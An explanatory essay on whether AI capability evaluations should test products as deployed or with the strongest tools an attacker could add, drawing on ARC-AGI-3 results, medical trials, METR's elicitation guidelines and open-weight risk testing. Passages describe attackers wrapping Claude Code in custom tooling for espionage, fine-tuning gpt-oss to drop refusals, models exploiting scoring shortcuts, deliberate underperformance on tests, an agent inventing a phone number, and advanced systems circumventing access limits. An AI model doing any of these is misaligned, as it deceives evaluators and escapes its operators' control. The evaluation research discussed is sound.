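# Which tools should an AI capability evaluation grant? The product as deployed or the strongest tools someone could add

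## Why a capability claim depends on the tools a model is given

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, such as write working software, find a security flaw or plan a chemistry experiment. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent groups run their own. Customers and researchers use the results to compare models, and developers and regulators use them to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need special precautions.

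Most AI models now work with tools, such as a web browser, a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer) or a specialist program, and users can often add more. An evaluator has to decide which tools to grant during a test. The two obvious choices are the tools the product offers today and the strongest tools somebody could plausibly add, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

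### One question, three systems

Suppose someone asks a language model how much wetter their home town has become since 1990. The model itself is a large set of learned numbers, called parameters, and the architecture that uses them to turn input text into output text. With nothing else attached, the model can draw only on its training, so its answer may be a rough figure based on what it learned about the region's wetter winters.

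A model with a browser can find the weather service's records for the local station, but adding up some 13,000 daily readings in text is slow and error-prone. If it also has a terminal, it can download the file, write a ten-line script, run it and report the change in rainfall to the millimetre. The model's parameters are the same whichever tools it has.

The browser and the terminal are tools, meaning things outside the model that it can call during a task. The model produces only text, so it cannot operate them directly. A surrounding program, the harness, does this for it; many sources call this program a scaffold. The harness finds a request such as "run this command" in the model's text, carries it out, adds the output to the model's next input, and repeats until the task ends. It also contains prompts, a memory of earlier steps and rules for what happens after an error. "Affordance"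 is a broader term for any resource or opportunity to act on the world that is available to an AI system, including tools and access to money.

Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to draw out what a model can do, for example by rewriting the prompt, improving the harness or adding a tool. It can also include fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's parameters. The budget is the allowance of attempts, time, money and tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Safeguards would also have mattered if the question had been about nerve agents. These are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits that a developer applies to prevent harm.

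All of this, apart from the model's name, is the configuration. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction, separating a system's identity (its architecture, parameters and version) from its operational context (the access method, settings, auxiliary tools and inference budget).

The claim "This model can work out the change in rainfall" is true if the model has the terminal and probably false if it doesn't. People often make such claims without stating the configuration. A claim's reference configuration is the one the claim is about, whether or not anyone states it, and much of the argument over tools is about which reference configuration to choose.

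### The candidates, and why nobody tests a true maximum

The as-deployed configuration is the set of tools, harness and safeguards that a named product offers its users on a given date. For the rainfall question, that might be a chat application as it stands this month, including its browser if it has one.

The strongest credible configuration is the best set of tools and harness that a specified user or attacker could plausibly assemble. It depends on who is specified, since a curious teenager and an intelligence service can assemble very different configurations.

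A fixed configuration is one set of tools and one or a few harnesses that the evaluator keeps the same across models so that their scores can be compared. It doesn't have to resemble any product or attacker's setup.

In practice, "maximal" tools means the strongest credible ones. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes the ideal as a harness built specially for each task and system, but calls that impractical for now. It therefore defines "maximum elicitation" as the strongest credible performance under a defined budget. A complete list of possible tools doesn't exist either, since people keep writing new ones.

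Even with unlimited time, it would be strange to measure a model's literal maximum, because a strong enough tool does the task itself. If one of the permitted tools is a web page that displays the rainfall answer, almost any model would count as able to find it. Something close to this happened in tests with Duke University, reported by The Decoder. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, scored 97.1% on a familiar game environment with a handmade harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, keeps such harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wants to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the people who built the harness.

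### Where tools sit in the causal chain

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) treats tools as one cause of what an AI system does. The paper, written for Apollo Research, a London organisation that evaluates AI systems, traces causes backwards from possible harm. A system affects the world through its behaviour, which depends on the affordances available to it (including tools), its capabilities, and its propensities (tendencies to do one thing rather than another). Capabilities and propensities depend on the internal structure the system acquired through learning, and that learning depends on computing power and training data. Human decisions about security, deployment, training and governance shape all of these.

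Affordances matter in this scheme because they settle which capabilities the system can exercise now, and Sharkey and colleagues accordingly want audits when affordances change. They define capabilities at three levels:

- Absolute capabilities are the behaviours that a system could exhibit "given any hypothetical set of available affordances".
- Contextual capabilities are the behaviours that it could exhibit right now, in its current environment, with the affordances it currently has.
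- Reachable capabilities include the contextual ones, plus whatever the system could do with further affordances that it could eventually obtain from where it stands.

A system without internet access may be absolutely capable of browsing the web, but it is not contextually capable of it. If a model cannot add two six-digit numbers but has a browser, addition is a reachable capability because the model can navigate to a calculator application. Under these definitions, a new tool leaves absolute capabilities constant and enlarges the other two sets. Some tools therefore grant much more than they appear to. For example, an evaluator who provides a terminal with an internet connection also provides whatever software the model can find and install.

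The division is less clean in practice. Models usually need instructions for an unfamiliar tool. Sharkey and colleagues count the tool's interface as an affordance but prompts as part of the system, so changing a prompt can change absolute capabilities. In their example, adding documentation for attack software to the system prompt of a model with no skill in cyberattacks may produce a system that has the skill. A plugin that comes with its own manual can therefore change what the system could do in principle as well as what it can do today. Absolute capability also covers every hypothetical affordance, so, like the literal maximum, it is impossible to test directly.

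### What "can" leaves open

On one long-standing view in philosophy, being able to do something means that you would do it if you tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this view to AI without supposing that models have intentions. They say a model "tries" to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. On their account, a model has a capability if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries.

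One proposed behavioural test of whether a model is really adding is to vary the question. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is really adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23 and stay the same when the question asks for "the sum of" the two numbers. A model instructed to reply 57 to everything gets the original question right but fails the test because its answer doesn't change when 24 replaces 23.

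Background conditions affect a model as lighting affects a human expert. Someone who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery keeps that ability in a badly lit room, even if she gets the vase wrong. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the core function that its parameters compute. Nearly everything else is a background condition, including prompts, content filters and connections to outside systems that run code the model writes.

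A lamp helps an expert use the eyesight she already has, but a tool such as a terminal or calculator can do the task itself. The behavioural test does not separate these cases. A model that passes 23 + 34 to a calculator will respond to changes in the numbers but not in the wording, so it counts as trying to add, and it succeeds. Whether it "can add" depends on whether the calculator may be among the background conditions, and a definition that requires only "some set" of conditions does not settle that. Harding and Sharadin accept that the boundary of a model is largely a matter of convention. They suggest that scaffolding that stays the same in every evaluation may reasonably count as part of the model, and that very elaborate scaffolding may amount to a new model.

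For practical claims about a deployed product, they ask the evaluator to state which conditions are fixed and which may vary. In a web application, for example, users typically control only the prompt. This is close to testing the product as deployed. For comparisons between models, they recommend giving each model the conditions in which it does best, because identical conditions can handicap one model more than another. That is a real objection to fixed configurations, and a recent benchmark result suggests how large the handicap can be.

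### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by acting, and they are scored on how few actions they need compared with human testers. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation published two headline scores for the model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*: 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

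The Standard harness is a minimal interface that is the same for every developer's model, and it carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses context-management features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and applies compaction, which condenses a long history so that the important parts still fit in the model's input.

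OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains why the harness matters so much. With the official harness, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its private reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs on Astra support this finding at every level of reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

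| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the model scored 98.6% with the Provider Adapter and 62.7% without it. At high effort, it scored 99.9% and 54.8%. The Provider Adapter runs cost less at every setting, at about $17,000 against $26,000 for maximum effort. The small differences among the Provider Adapter scores probably mean little, since each comes from a single ARC Prize run.

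Astra's 62.7% supports the claim that it does far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8%, under the same minimal interface. Astra's 99.9% supports a claim about what it achieves with the memory features that OpenAI built for it. OpenAI uses the same features in ChatGPT and in its coding product Codex, so the conditions behind this score are closer to those users meet. Comparing one model's score from the first setup with another's from the second is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concedes that the outlet's own launch coverage had set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%.

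The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% is a harness effect and is not evidence of what external tools add. ARC Prize leaves code execution and web search off by default and declares any exception, and the Provider Adapter changes only what the model retains. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a tool, in a separate harness called PRO-LONG that included a sandbox for running code. Astra wrote its own software for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route-finder, then a program for the combat rules, then another to predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no code interpreter.

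### What a failure does not rule out

Treating Sol's 13.3% as the limit of its ability would have been wrong by a factor of almost three, with no change to the model. The reason is partly logical. One good demonstration is enough to show that a model can do something, because the claim is only that it reliably succeeds in at least one permitted configuration. Showing that it cannot would mean ruling out success in every permitted configuration, and the evaluator has tried only a few. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore treats demonstrated abilities as a lower bound, since the system may do significantly better in real use. Sharkey and colleagues take the same view of behavioural tests. They hope that research into the internal workings of models will one day support firmer claims that a model lacks an ability, though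 in 2023 they judged that field to be in its infancy.

A model may also fail because it did not attempt the task. If it refuses or deliberately underperforms, the evaluator learns about its propensities or safeguards but rather little about its capabilities. Harding and Sharadin would therefore discard outputs in which the model was not "trying".

Successes need checking as well. OpenAI cites a test of its model GPT-5.4 by METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long a skilled person would need. The first estimate was roughly 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 after human reviewers disqualified successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut in the task or its scoring. Tools can add to this problem, since a model with a browser may find a benchmark's answers online. Even a genuine success with a terminal shows what the model can do with a terminal,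 which may be more than it can do alone.

The asymmetry matters most for safety. Many developers' policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards or limits. To show that its model is below a threshold, a developer has to make an inability claim, which says that the system is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes it as common knowledge that tests give only a lower bound on capability. On the usual explanation, an inability claim is only as strong as the effort put into testing it.

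A failed test is better evidence for a narrow claim that a model lacks a capability than for a broad one. If the claim covers one product this month, with its tools fixed, the evaluator has little to vary except the prompts, so a thorough search that never elicits the capability is fairly good evidence. The same result provides very little evidence about what a skilled attacker could build around the model, because the attacker could add tools that the evaluator left out.

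## The case for testing the product as users get it

The case for testing a product as deployed begins with questions about how that product will perform in use. A hospital choosing a diagnostic assistant, for example, needs to know how well its own doctors will do with the one it would buy. It has little use for the best score an engineer could get out of the underlying model. The product has a known set of tools, so an evaluator can directly test how doctors do with it.

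The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* extends the reasoning to ordinary users, most of whom experience AI's features and risks through applications built on top of models. The institute reports that when directors of an international network of AI evaluation bodies discussed the matter in December 2025, they stressed that tests should represent a system's purpose and reflect how real users interact with it.

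If a model is tested with different tools from the product's, its score can make the product look better or worse to a buyer than it is. An accountancy firm might read that a model is good at calculations, then buy a chat application that lacks the terminal the model relied on in the test.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a product because the bare model looks weak. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, attributes this mistake to people who call language models "just autocomplete". One of Lin's counterexamples is GeneGPT, which connects an OpenAI model to public databases of genetic information. It scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, while models tested without added tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The databases may not account for the whole gap, but a geneticist who judged GeneGPT by the bare models' scores would badly underestimate it. Lin concludes that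 evaluators should assess the deployed configuration rather than the base model or a sample of its default chat.

Testing under real conditions also exposes problems that laboratory tests leave out. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, asked an AI agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where some credentials were stored. It also invented a phone number for Apple's review form. The total cost was about $1,000, of which $25 went on writing the app and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. An ordinary coding benchmark would not have revealed the invented number or the cost of checking the review.

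### GPT-4 alone and GPT-4 with a doctor

Lin's best evidence comes from two medical trials. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 US physicians to two groups of 25. One group could use ChatGPT Plus, then running GPT-4, along with their usual reference sources. The other group had only the usual sources. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The cases were unpublished, so the model could not have learned them in training. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from gave marks for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

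Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it had 74%. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The study's researchers also gave the cases to GPT-4 alone, using a prompt they had refined beforehand, and its median score over three runs was 92%.

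A hospital that bought ChatGPT accounts for its doctors after seeing the 92% would have been disappointed, which illustrates why buyers should ask for results from the product in use.

The second trial kept the same cases and scoring scheme but changed how the doctor and the model worked together. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 a long system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's text) and did no fine-tuning. The prompt instructed the model to analyse the case itself, compare its analysis with the doctor's, criticise both and invite discussion. Of the 70 physicians, 27 saw the model's opinion before giving their own, and 43 answered first and then consulted the model.

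| Trial | Doctors with usual sources | Doctors with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues (means) | 75% | 85% (model first), 82% (doctor first) | 87% |

Lin's summary is that "The model did not change; the workflow did." This is probably right, but the workflow was not the only difference between the trials. They took place about a year apart, and Everett and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI may have updated GPT-4 in the meantime. The model's similar scores when working alone suggest that any updates mattered little. Participants in the later trial also used generative AI more often, with 27 of the 70 physicians using it at least weekly, compared with 8 of the 50 in the earlier trial.

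The 75% baseline in *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 preprint by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, comes from the physicians who answered before consulting the model. Part of their rise to 82% could therefore come from taking a second look at the case. The preprint calls its results hypothesis-generating because the study used written cases, not real patients.

Neither trial varied GPT-4's tools, so the results cannot show how much tools matter or which ones an evaluator should grant. But they show that a model's score when working alone can be a poor guide to what people achieve with it, and that instructions and the order of work can change the result.

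Giving the model the doctor's diagnoses first also influenced its own list, even though the system prompt told it to complete its own analysis before considering the doctor's. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it received them first, but only 3% of the time when it did not.

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), clinicians included the right diagnosis in their top three 57.5% of the time with AI and 37.2% without it. GPT-5 alone did so 77.1% of the time, so its solo score overstated what clinicians would achieve with it, even though it helped them considerably. Better clinical decisions may also not lead to better health. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*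 (2026) describes a tool that improved the quality of clinical decisions but did not significantly change short-term patient outcomes.

The two GPT-4 trials also show that as-deployed testing is a poor guide to a product that its buyer can easily change. The first trial gave a fair picture of how well ChatGPT Plus worked for doctors in December 2023. But a hospital that judged GPT-4 by that result would have given up on a model that probably needed only better instructions, which the hospital could have written itself.

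### Harm depends on the surroundings too

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument about safety in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024). They start with phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might only mention an urgent deadline at work, while the harmful part is the web page behind the link. The model never sees that page, so it could refuse every phishing email only by refusing to write emails at all.

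Narayanan and Kapoor think biological weapons present the same difficulty. Someone trying to make one has to obtain materials, keep cultures alive, avoid infection and spread the result. Most of the questions they might ask a model would be about ordinary biology. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that an evaluator has to specify a context before a question about safety makes sense, and that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. For phishing, these include email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

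Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), accepts many of their points but objects to the blanket statement. It argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that deciding which go where takes judgement. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say that work on the model is useful.

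If risk depends on context, it seems natural to test the product in the context where people use it, and this works well for accidents and ordinary customers. It works much less well for the misuse that Narayanan and Kapoor mainly have in mind, because a criminal can take the model out of the context the developer chose. A test of the chat application doesn't include the phisher's malicious page, list of victims or any software the phisher supplies to connect them.

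Narayanan and Kapoor want evaluators to go beyond testing the product as sold and build better attack systems, so that defenders get early warning when AI can carry out a whole sequence of steps. In their example, the steps are gathering information from social media, sending a phishing email, taking over an account, stealing data and hiding the traces. They doubt that developers will build the most powerful version, because a developer that did might have to admit it was knowingly releasing a model fit for hacking. Kapoor, Narayanan and other colleagues also want tests of the best an agent can do under favourable conditions.

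The argument from context gives a good reason to evaluate a whole system rather than a bare model. But an attacker's system is also a whole system, so the argument gives no reason to test the developer's version instead of the attacker's.

### A missing tool as a safeguard

A different argument does favour the developer's version, namely that leaving out a tool can protect against misuse. A product with no way to send email cannot send a phishing email, however well the model writes one. If an evaluator adds an email tool and then reports that the system can run a phishing campaign, that result applies to a system without the original protection.

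Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) develop this idea in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, written for Apollo Research. Loss of control means, roughly, that people can no longer manage, direct or stop an AI system. Researchers disagree about which capabilities would make this possible and at what level they would become dangerous. Stix and colleagues therefore concentrate on what an organisation can decide today: where it deploys the system, which affordances it grants and which permissions it attaches to them.

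A permission authorises a particular use of an affordance. For example, an agent might have access to a social media site and permission to read posts but not publish them. Access to cloud account creation and credential management is more worrying because it could let a system allocate itself more resources or increase its own privileges. Without that access, the system cannot use the associated capability. Stix and colleagues advise organisations to ask whether a task needs each affordance, consider everything the affordance makes possible, and restrict permissions to the minimum.

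In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, these restrictions reduce a system's contextual capabilities but not its absolute capabilities. The contextual ones are surely more useful to know about for someone deciding whether to install an agent in a power station. A test with unrestricted internet access could make a well-contained system look as dangerous as one with no containment, which would leave the operator little reason to pay for containment.

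However, a missing tool protects only if nobody can add it. The power station's operator controls the network and wants the restriction to hold, but in a case of misuse, the user wants to get round it. If a chat application has no browser and cannot send email, its user can still paste in web pages and copy its text into an email program. Doing this by hand is slow, which may be a real protection when someone wants to send a million messages but is hardly any protection for one carefully chosen victim.

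The restriction may not last even where the operator wants to keep it. Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to broaden what AI systems may do, because limiting a system's affordances also limits its usefulness. They also think it plausible that much more advanced systems will persuade people to grant further access, or get around the limits on their own.

An evaluator who wants to count a missing tool as a safeguard should therefore test whether it is really missing, by trying to add it as a user could, through settings, plugins or copying and pasting, and by checking whether the tools already present can do the same job, as a terminal often can. Reporting the ability and the protection separately, as the safeguards reports in some developers' frameworks do, also helps because readers can then see what would happen if the protection failed.

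### One model, many products

Developers commonly sell the same model in several forms. It may be available in a chat application with web search, in a coding agent that can edit files and run commands, and through an API, which lets customers connect the model to their own software. Lin supports system-level evaluation by pointing out that one base model can support qualitatively different systems depending on what surrounds it, but this also means that "the model as deployed" is not a single configuration to test.

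An evaluator could reasonably test a chat application and a coding agent separately and give each its own result, but this doesn't work for an API. The API may come with some optional tools, but customers bring the rest. One customer might connect the model to a database of recipes and another to software that scans networks for weaknesses, and both would be using the API as the developer intended.

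Which product represents the model also matters. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to treat its coding agent, Codex, as a minimum, but Codex would be an odd choice for measuring what the average ChatGPT user can do.

The natural reply is that every claim should name the product and the date. Instead of writing "This model cannot find security flaws," an evaluator would write "This chat application, with these tools, did not find security flaws in June 2026." This claim is much better, and it may be enough for consumer protection.

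The *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), from the Media Ecosystem Observatory at McGill University, tested the consumer applications of four of the most widely used chatbots, including ChatGPT, and not just the underlying models. It compared the results with the categories of harm proposed in Canada's Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. A test of whether these products protect the Canadians who use them should count a filter that exists only in the application. The results would not apply to an API customer who uses the same model without that filter.

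Even a product name and a date may not identify what the evaluator tested. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (2026) reviews public documentation from 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them. No provider's documentation let an outsider fully trace a published safety evaluation to the system that users now reach. A provider can change the system prompt, the filters or the rules that route requests between models without changing the product's name. An evaluator can record the tools, the settings and any version number, but only the provider can disclose the rest.

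Even with better records, the claim would not cover the case that matters most. Suppose the developer of the chat application that found no security flaws in June also sells the model through an API. An attacker can buy access the same afternoon and connect the model to a code analyser, a terminal and a scanner. The claim about the chat application remains true, but it does not help the organisation under attack. To assess the API usefully, an evaluator has to decide which tools a capable customer would connect to it, and cannot determine this from the product as sold.

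## The case for testing with the strongest tools someone could add

An evaluator can test a model with the best tools a capable outsider could attach to it, instead of testing the product as sold. The argument for doing so is that people who want to misuse a model choose their own tools, that adding a tool costs very little compared with training a model, and that a model that fails a dangerous task with weak tools may complete it with better ones. If all of this is true, an evaluator who tests only with weak tools can declare a dangerous model safe.

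A documented attack supports the first premise. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes attackers who built their own framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They connected it to other software through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to tools. According to VentureBeat, they used ordinary security-testing programs and relied very little on proprietary software. A test of Claude Code with only the tools Anthropic supplies would have left out the framework and the security programs.

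Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques for improving a model after its initial training. They estimated that teaching one model to use a web browser took about 0.01% of the computing power spent on its initial training. Teaching another to use a calculator, a search engine and several other tools took about 0.1%, and on some tests that model then beat one trained with 20 times as much computing power. They put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, which few organisations can afford. A great many could afford 0.1% of that, or $50,000.

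These estimates leave out labour, which may be the main cost of a good harness. But developers now routinely train their models to call tools before releasing them, so adding another tool often takes no further training.

Better tools turn failure into success for some models and tasks but not others, and an evaluator can only find out whether they help by trying them. In 2026, Anthropic reported results from a benchmark of 41 known software vulnerabilities, whose hardest level required a model to run code of its own choosing on the target. Claude Mythos Preview did this for 21 of them. Only one other model did it at all, for two vulnerabilities, and it needed a proprietary harness. By contrast, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tried new harnesses on an OpenAI model in hacking exercises and found them minimally effective.

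### METR's guidelines for drawing out a model's abilities

METR, formerly called ARC Evals, published an early and full version of the argument in March 2024, as a set of elicitation guidelines on its ARC Evals website. The guidelines are for measuring what a model could do with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", which includes fine-tuning, better prompts and better tools.

METR gives three reasons for measuring what a model can do with the strongest tools added, not just as it stands. First, somebody may modify the model if the developer publishes it, a thief steals it or an employee has access to it. Second, even if the model is secure, it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompting and tooling could achieve, and a widely used model will have many users trying. Third, an outside evaluator may suspect that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the tasks in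 the test while keeping most of its underlying ability. Such cheating is harder if the evaluator works actively to make the model succeed. This reason would hold even if no user could add a tool.

No evaluator can build everything an attacker might build, so METR proposes a shortcut. The evaluator first gives the model basic fine-tuning in tool use, along with the best available harness and tools. At a minimum, the model needs room to reason in writing, a command line whose output it can read, and a way to manage tasks too long for its context window. The evaluator improves this setup on a set of practice tasks, tests the model on a separate set, and then sorts the failures by how easily more work would fix them.

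A spurious failure has little to do with the model's ability, and a small, general fix would remove it. For example, an agent might use basic download commands to browse the web even though it has a browsing tool, or the prompt might give the wrong syntax for a tool. METR tells evaluators to correct all such failures. They can repair the fault and run the task again, patch it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success.

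A "real" failure has no obvious fix. The model may not understand a technical concept, or the ideal tool may take a lot of work to design. In one of METR's examples, the model cannot compress everything it has learned during a long task into the space available. A better memory tool might solve that, if someone could work out how to build it. Evaluators should make an honest attempt to fix such failures on the practice tasks, but count any that remain in the test.

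METR calls a failure a tradeoff when it is easy to fix for one task but the fix may not carry over to others. Suppose a browsing tool fails to display the part of a web page that a task depends on. A few lines of code would fix that page, but nobody can write such fixes for every page on the internet. The evaluator can either fix the page during the test or improve the browser on the practice tasks and accept the failures that remain.

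In effect, an evaluator who follows this sorting supplies quick, general improvements but not a specialised tool that would take months to build. That seems reasonable for an attacker willing to make a moderate effort, but a government agency that can pay programmers for a year might overcome many of the failures METR classes as real. The method also makes the final score partly a matter of judgement, since no agent completed the runs that evaluators patched or counted as successes. When METR proposed the method, it had not yet run a full evaluation with it, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

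Evaluators who follow the method finish by declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR does not ask them to rule out that another team would find one after trying 100 different strategies. The declaration can therefore be honest even if the model turns out to be dangerous with a tool the evaluators never considered.

### Deciding which tools are plausible

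The main objection to this approach is that "plausibly" has no clear limit. It could cover a free vulnerability scanner that a student downloads, an intelligence service's private collection of attack software, and a tool better than either that someone releases next year. If the evaluator has to grant all of these, the strongest credible configuration becomes the strongest possible one, which nobody can test.

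The choice of tools depends partly on who the attacker is. Carter Musheno makes this point in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He compares an attack to climbing a ladder up to a gate. Each attacker already has some of the rungs, such as money, expertise, materials or tools, and AI may supply some of the missing ones. The same model can therefore give a well-equipped laboratory all it still needs for an attack without bringing a novice close to one.

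AI developers' safety policies often describe attackers vaguely. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, compared the attackers described in 12 developers' policies. Magic, a coding company, specifies an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power. Other policies use labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and Cohere's, NAVER's and Nvidia's describe no attacker at all. Zhang argues that nobody can check whether a test is realistic until the evaluator says which attacker it should be realistic for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly notes that one policy ties testing effort to attackers' resources but gives little detail on what those resources are.

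Zhang wants evaluators to specify, before they start, the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These details narrow down which tools the attacker could add. One attacker type Zhang takes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, is a single person proficient in information security, with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment. Such a person can install any free security program and write a simple harness, but cannot commission a custom one for $100,000.

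Specifying the assumed attacker also lets readers see what a result leaves out. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, assumes an attacker who has a general scientific education but no specialist expertise or laboratory, and who can query a commercial API repeatedly. The framework excludes autonomous agents that work for long periods, so a low score provides little evidence about what a hacker could do by connecting the same model to a terminal and leaving it to run.

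Even with a well-described attacker, the evaluator still has to guess which tools that person would think of. Some AI safety researchers avoid the guess by replacing the attacker with a "bounding adversary", a stand-in that is at least as capable. For example, a developer worried about lone terrorists might hire 100 full-time contractors to carry out a simulated attack with any tools they can find or write. If the contractors have more skill, labour and money than any lone terrorist and still fail, the terrorist would probably fail too. The developer then needs evidence that its own team is stronger than the people it is worried about, which is easier to debate than a list of plausible tools.

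Testing with the strongest tools someone could add works best when the model stays on the developer's servers. Other people will publish better tools after the test, and both terrorists and the contractors can download them. The developer can repeat the test as tools improve and restrict the model if the result changes. The same approach can work for a product that keeps changing if the developer tests each version as a fixed product.

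The approach works much less well when the developer releases an open-weight model, one whose parameters (or "weights") anyone can download. Anyone can then improve the model and share the result, and a developer can hardly hire a team to match the entire machine-learning research community. A later test might still reveal a danger, but by then the developer cannot withdraw the model.

### What each kind of access lets an outsider add

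The form in which a developer releases a model puts another limit on what is plausible.

| Access | Tools an outsider can add | What else the outsider can change | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat product | Plugins that the product accepts, plus any program the user operates by hand, copying text back and forth | Prompts | Filter and monitor use, remove tools, close accounts |
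| API | Any program the outsider can connect, including terminals, scanners and databases | Prompts, the whole harness and the number of attempts | Filter and monitor use, withdraw access |
| Fine-tuning through the developer's service | The same programs, plus training in how to use them | The model's behaviour, within the developer's rules | Inspect the training data, filter and monitor use, withdraw the modified model |
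| Open weights | The same programs, plus unrestricted training in how to use them | Anything, including the removal of refusals | Nothing to the copies people have downloaded |

Moving from the chat product to the API expands tool use the most, because software can then act on the model's output without a person in between. An outsider who can also fine-tune the model may get more out of the same tool, since a model may handle an unfamiliar tool badly until someone trains it on that tool.

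Wallace and colleagues tested the case in the last row of the table before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They assumed this attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch. Acting as the attacker, they first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests. For biology, they trained it further with a web browser, because earlier work at OpenAI had shown that browsing substantially raises scores on biological risk tests. For hacking, they gave it a terminal and trained it on exercises from security competitions.

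The modified model scored below OpenAI's o3 overall on the company's own tests, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. The two models scored about the same on outside biology tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This is a good example of a strong test for a specified attacker with a generous budget. But the researchers could not include tools that other people would write after the release. They also changed the training and the tools together, so their results don't show how much the tools contributed. When they compared gpt-oss with rival open-weight models, they did not give the rivals the same malicious training or tools, and they acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what those models could do at worst. Equal treatment might have raised the rivals' scores and made the extra risk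 from gpt-oss look smaller.

### When evaluators have an advantage over attackers

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute write in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that when evaluators try to misuse a model and fail, the result is reassuring only if they are better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. All of these methods depend on that condition.

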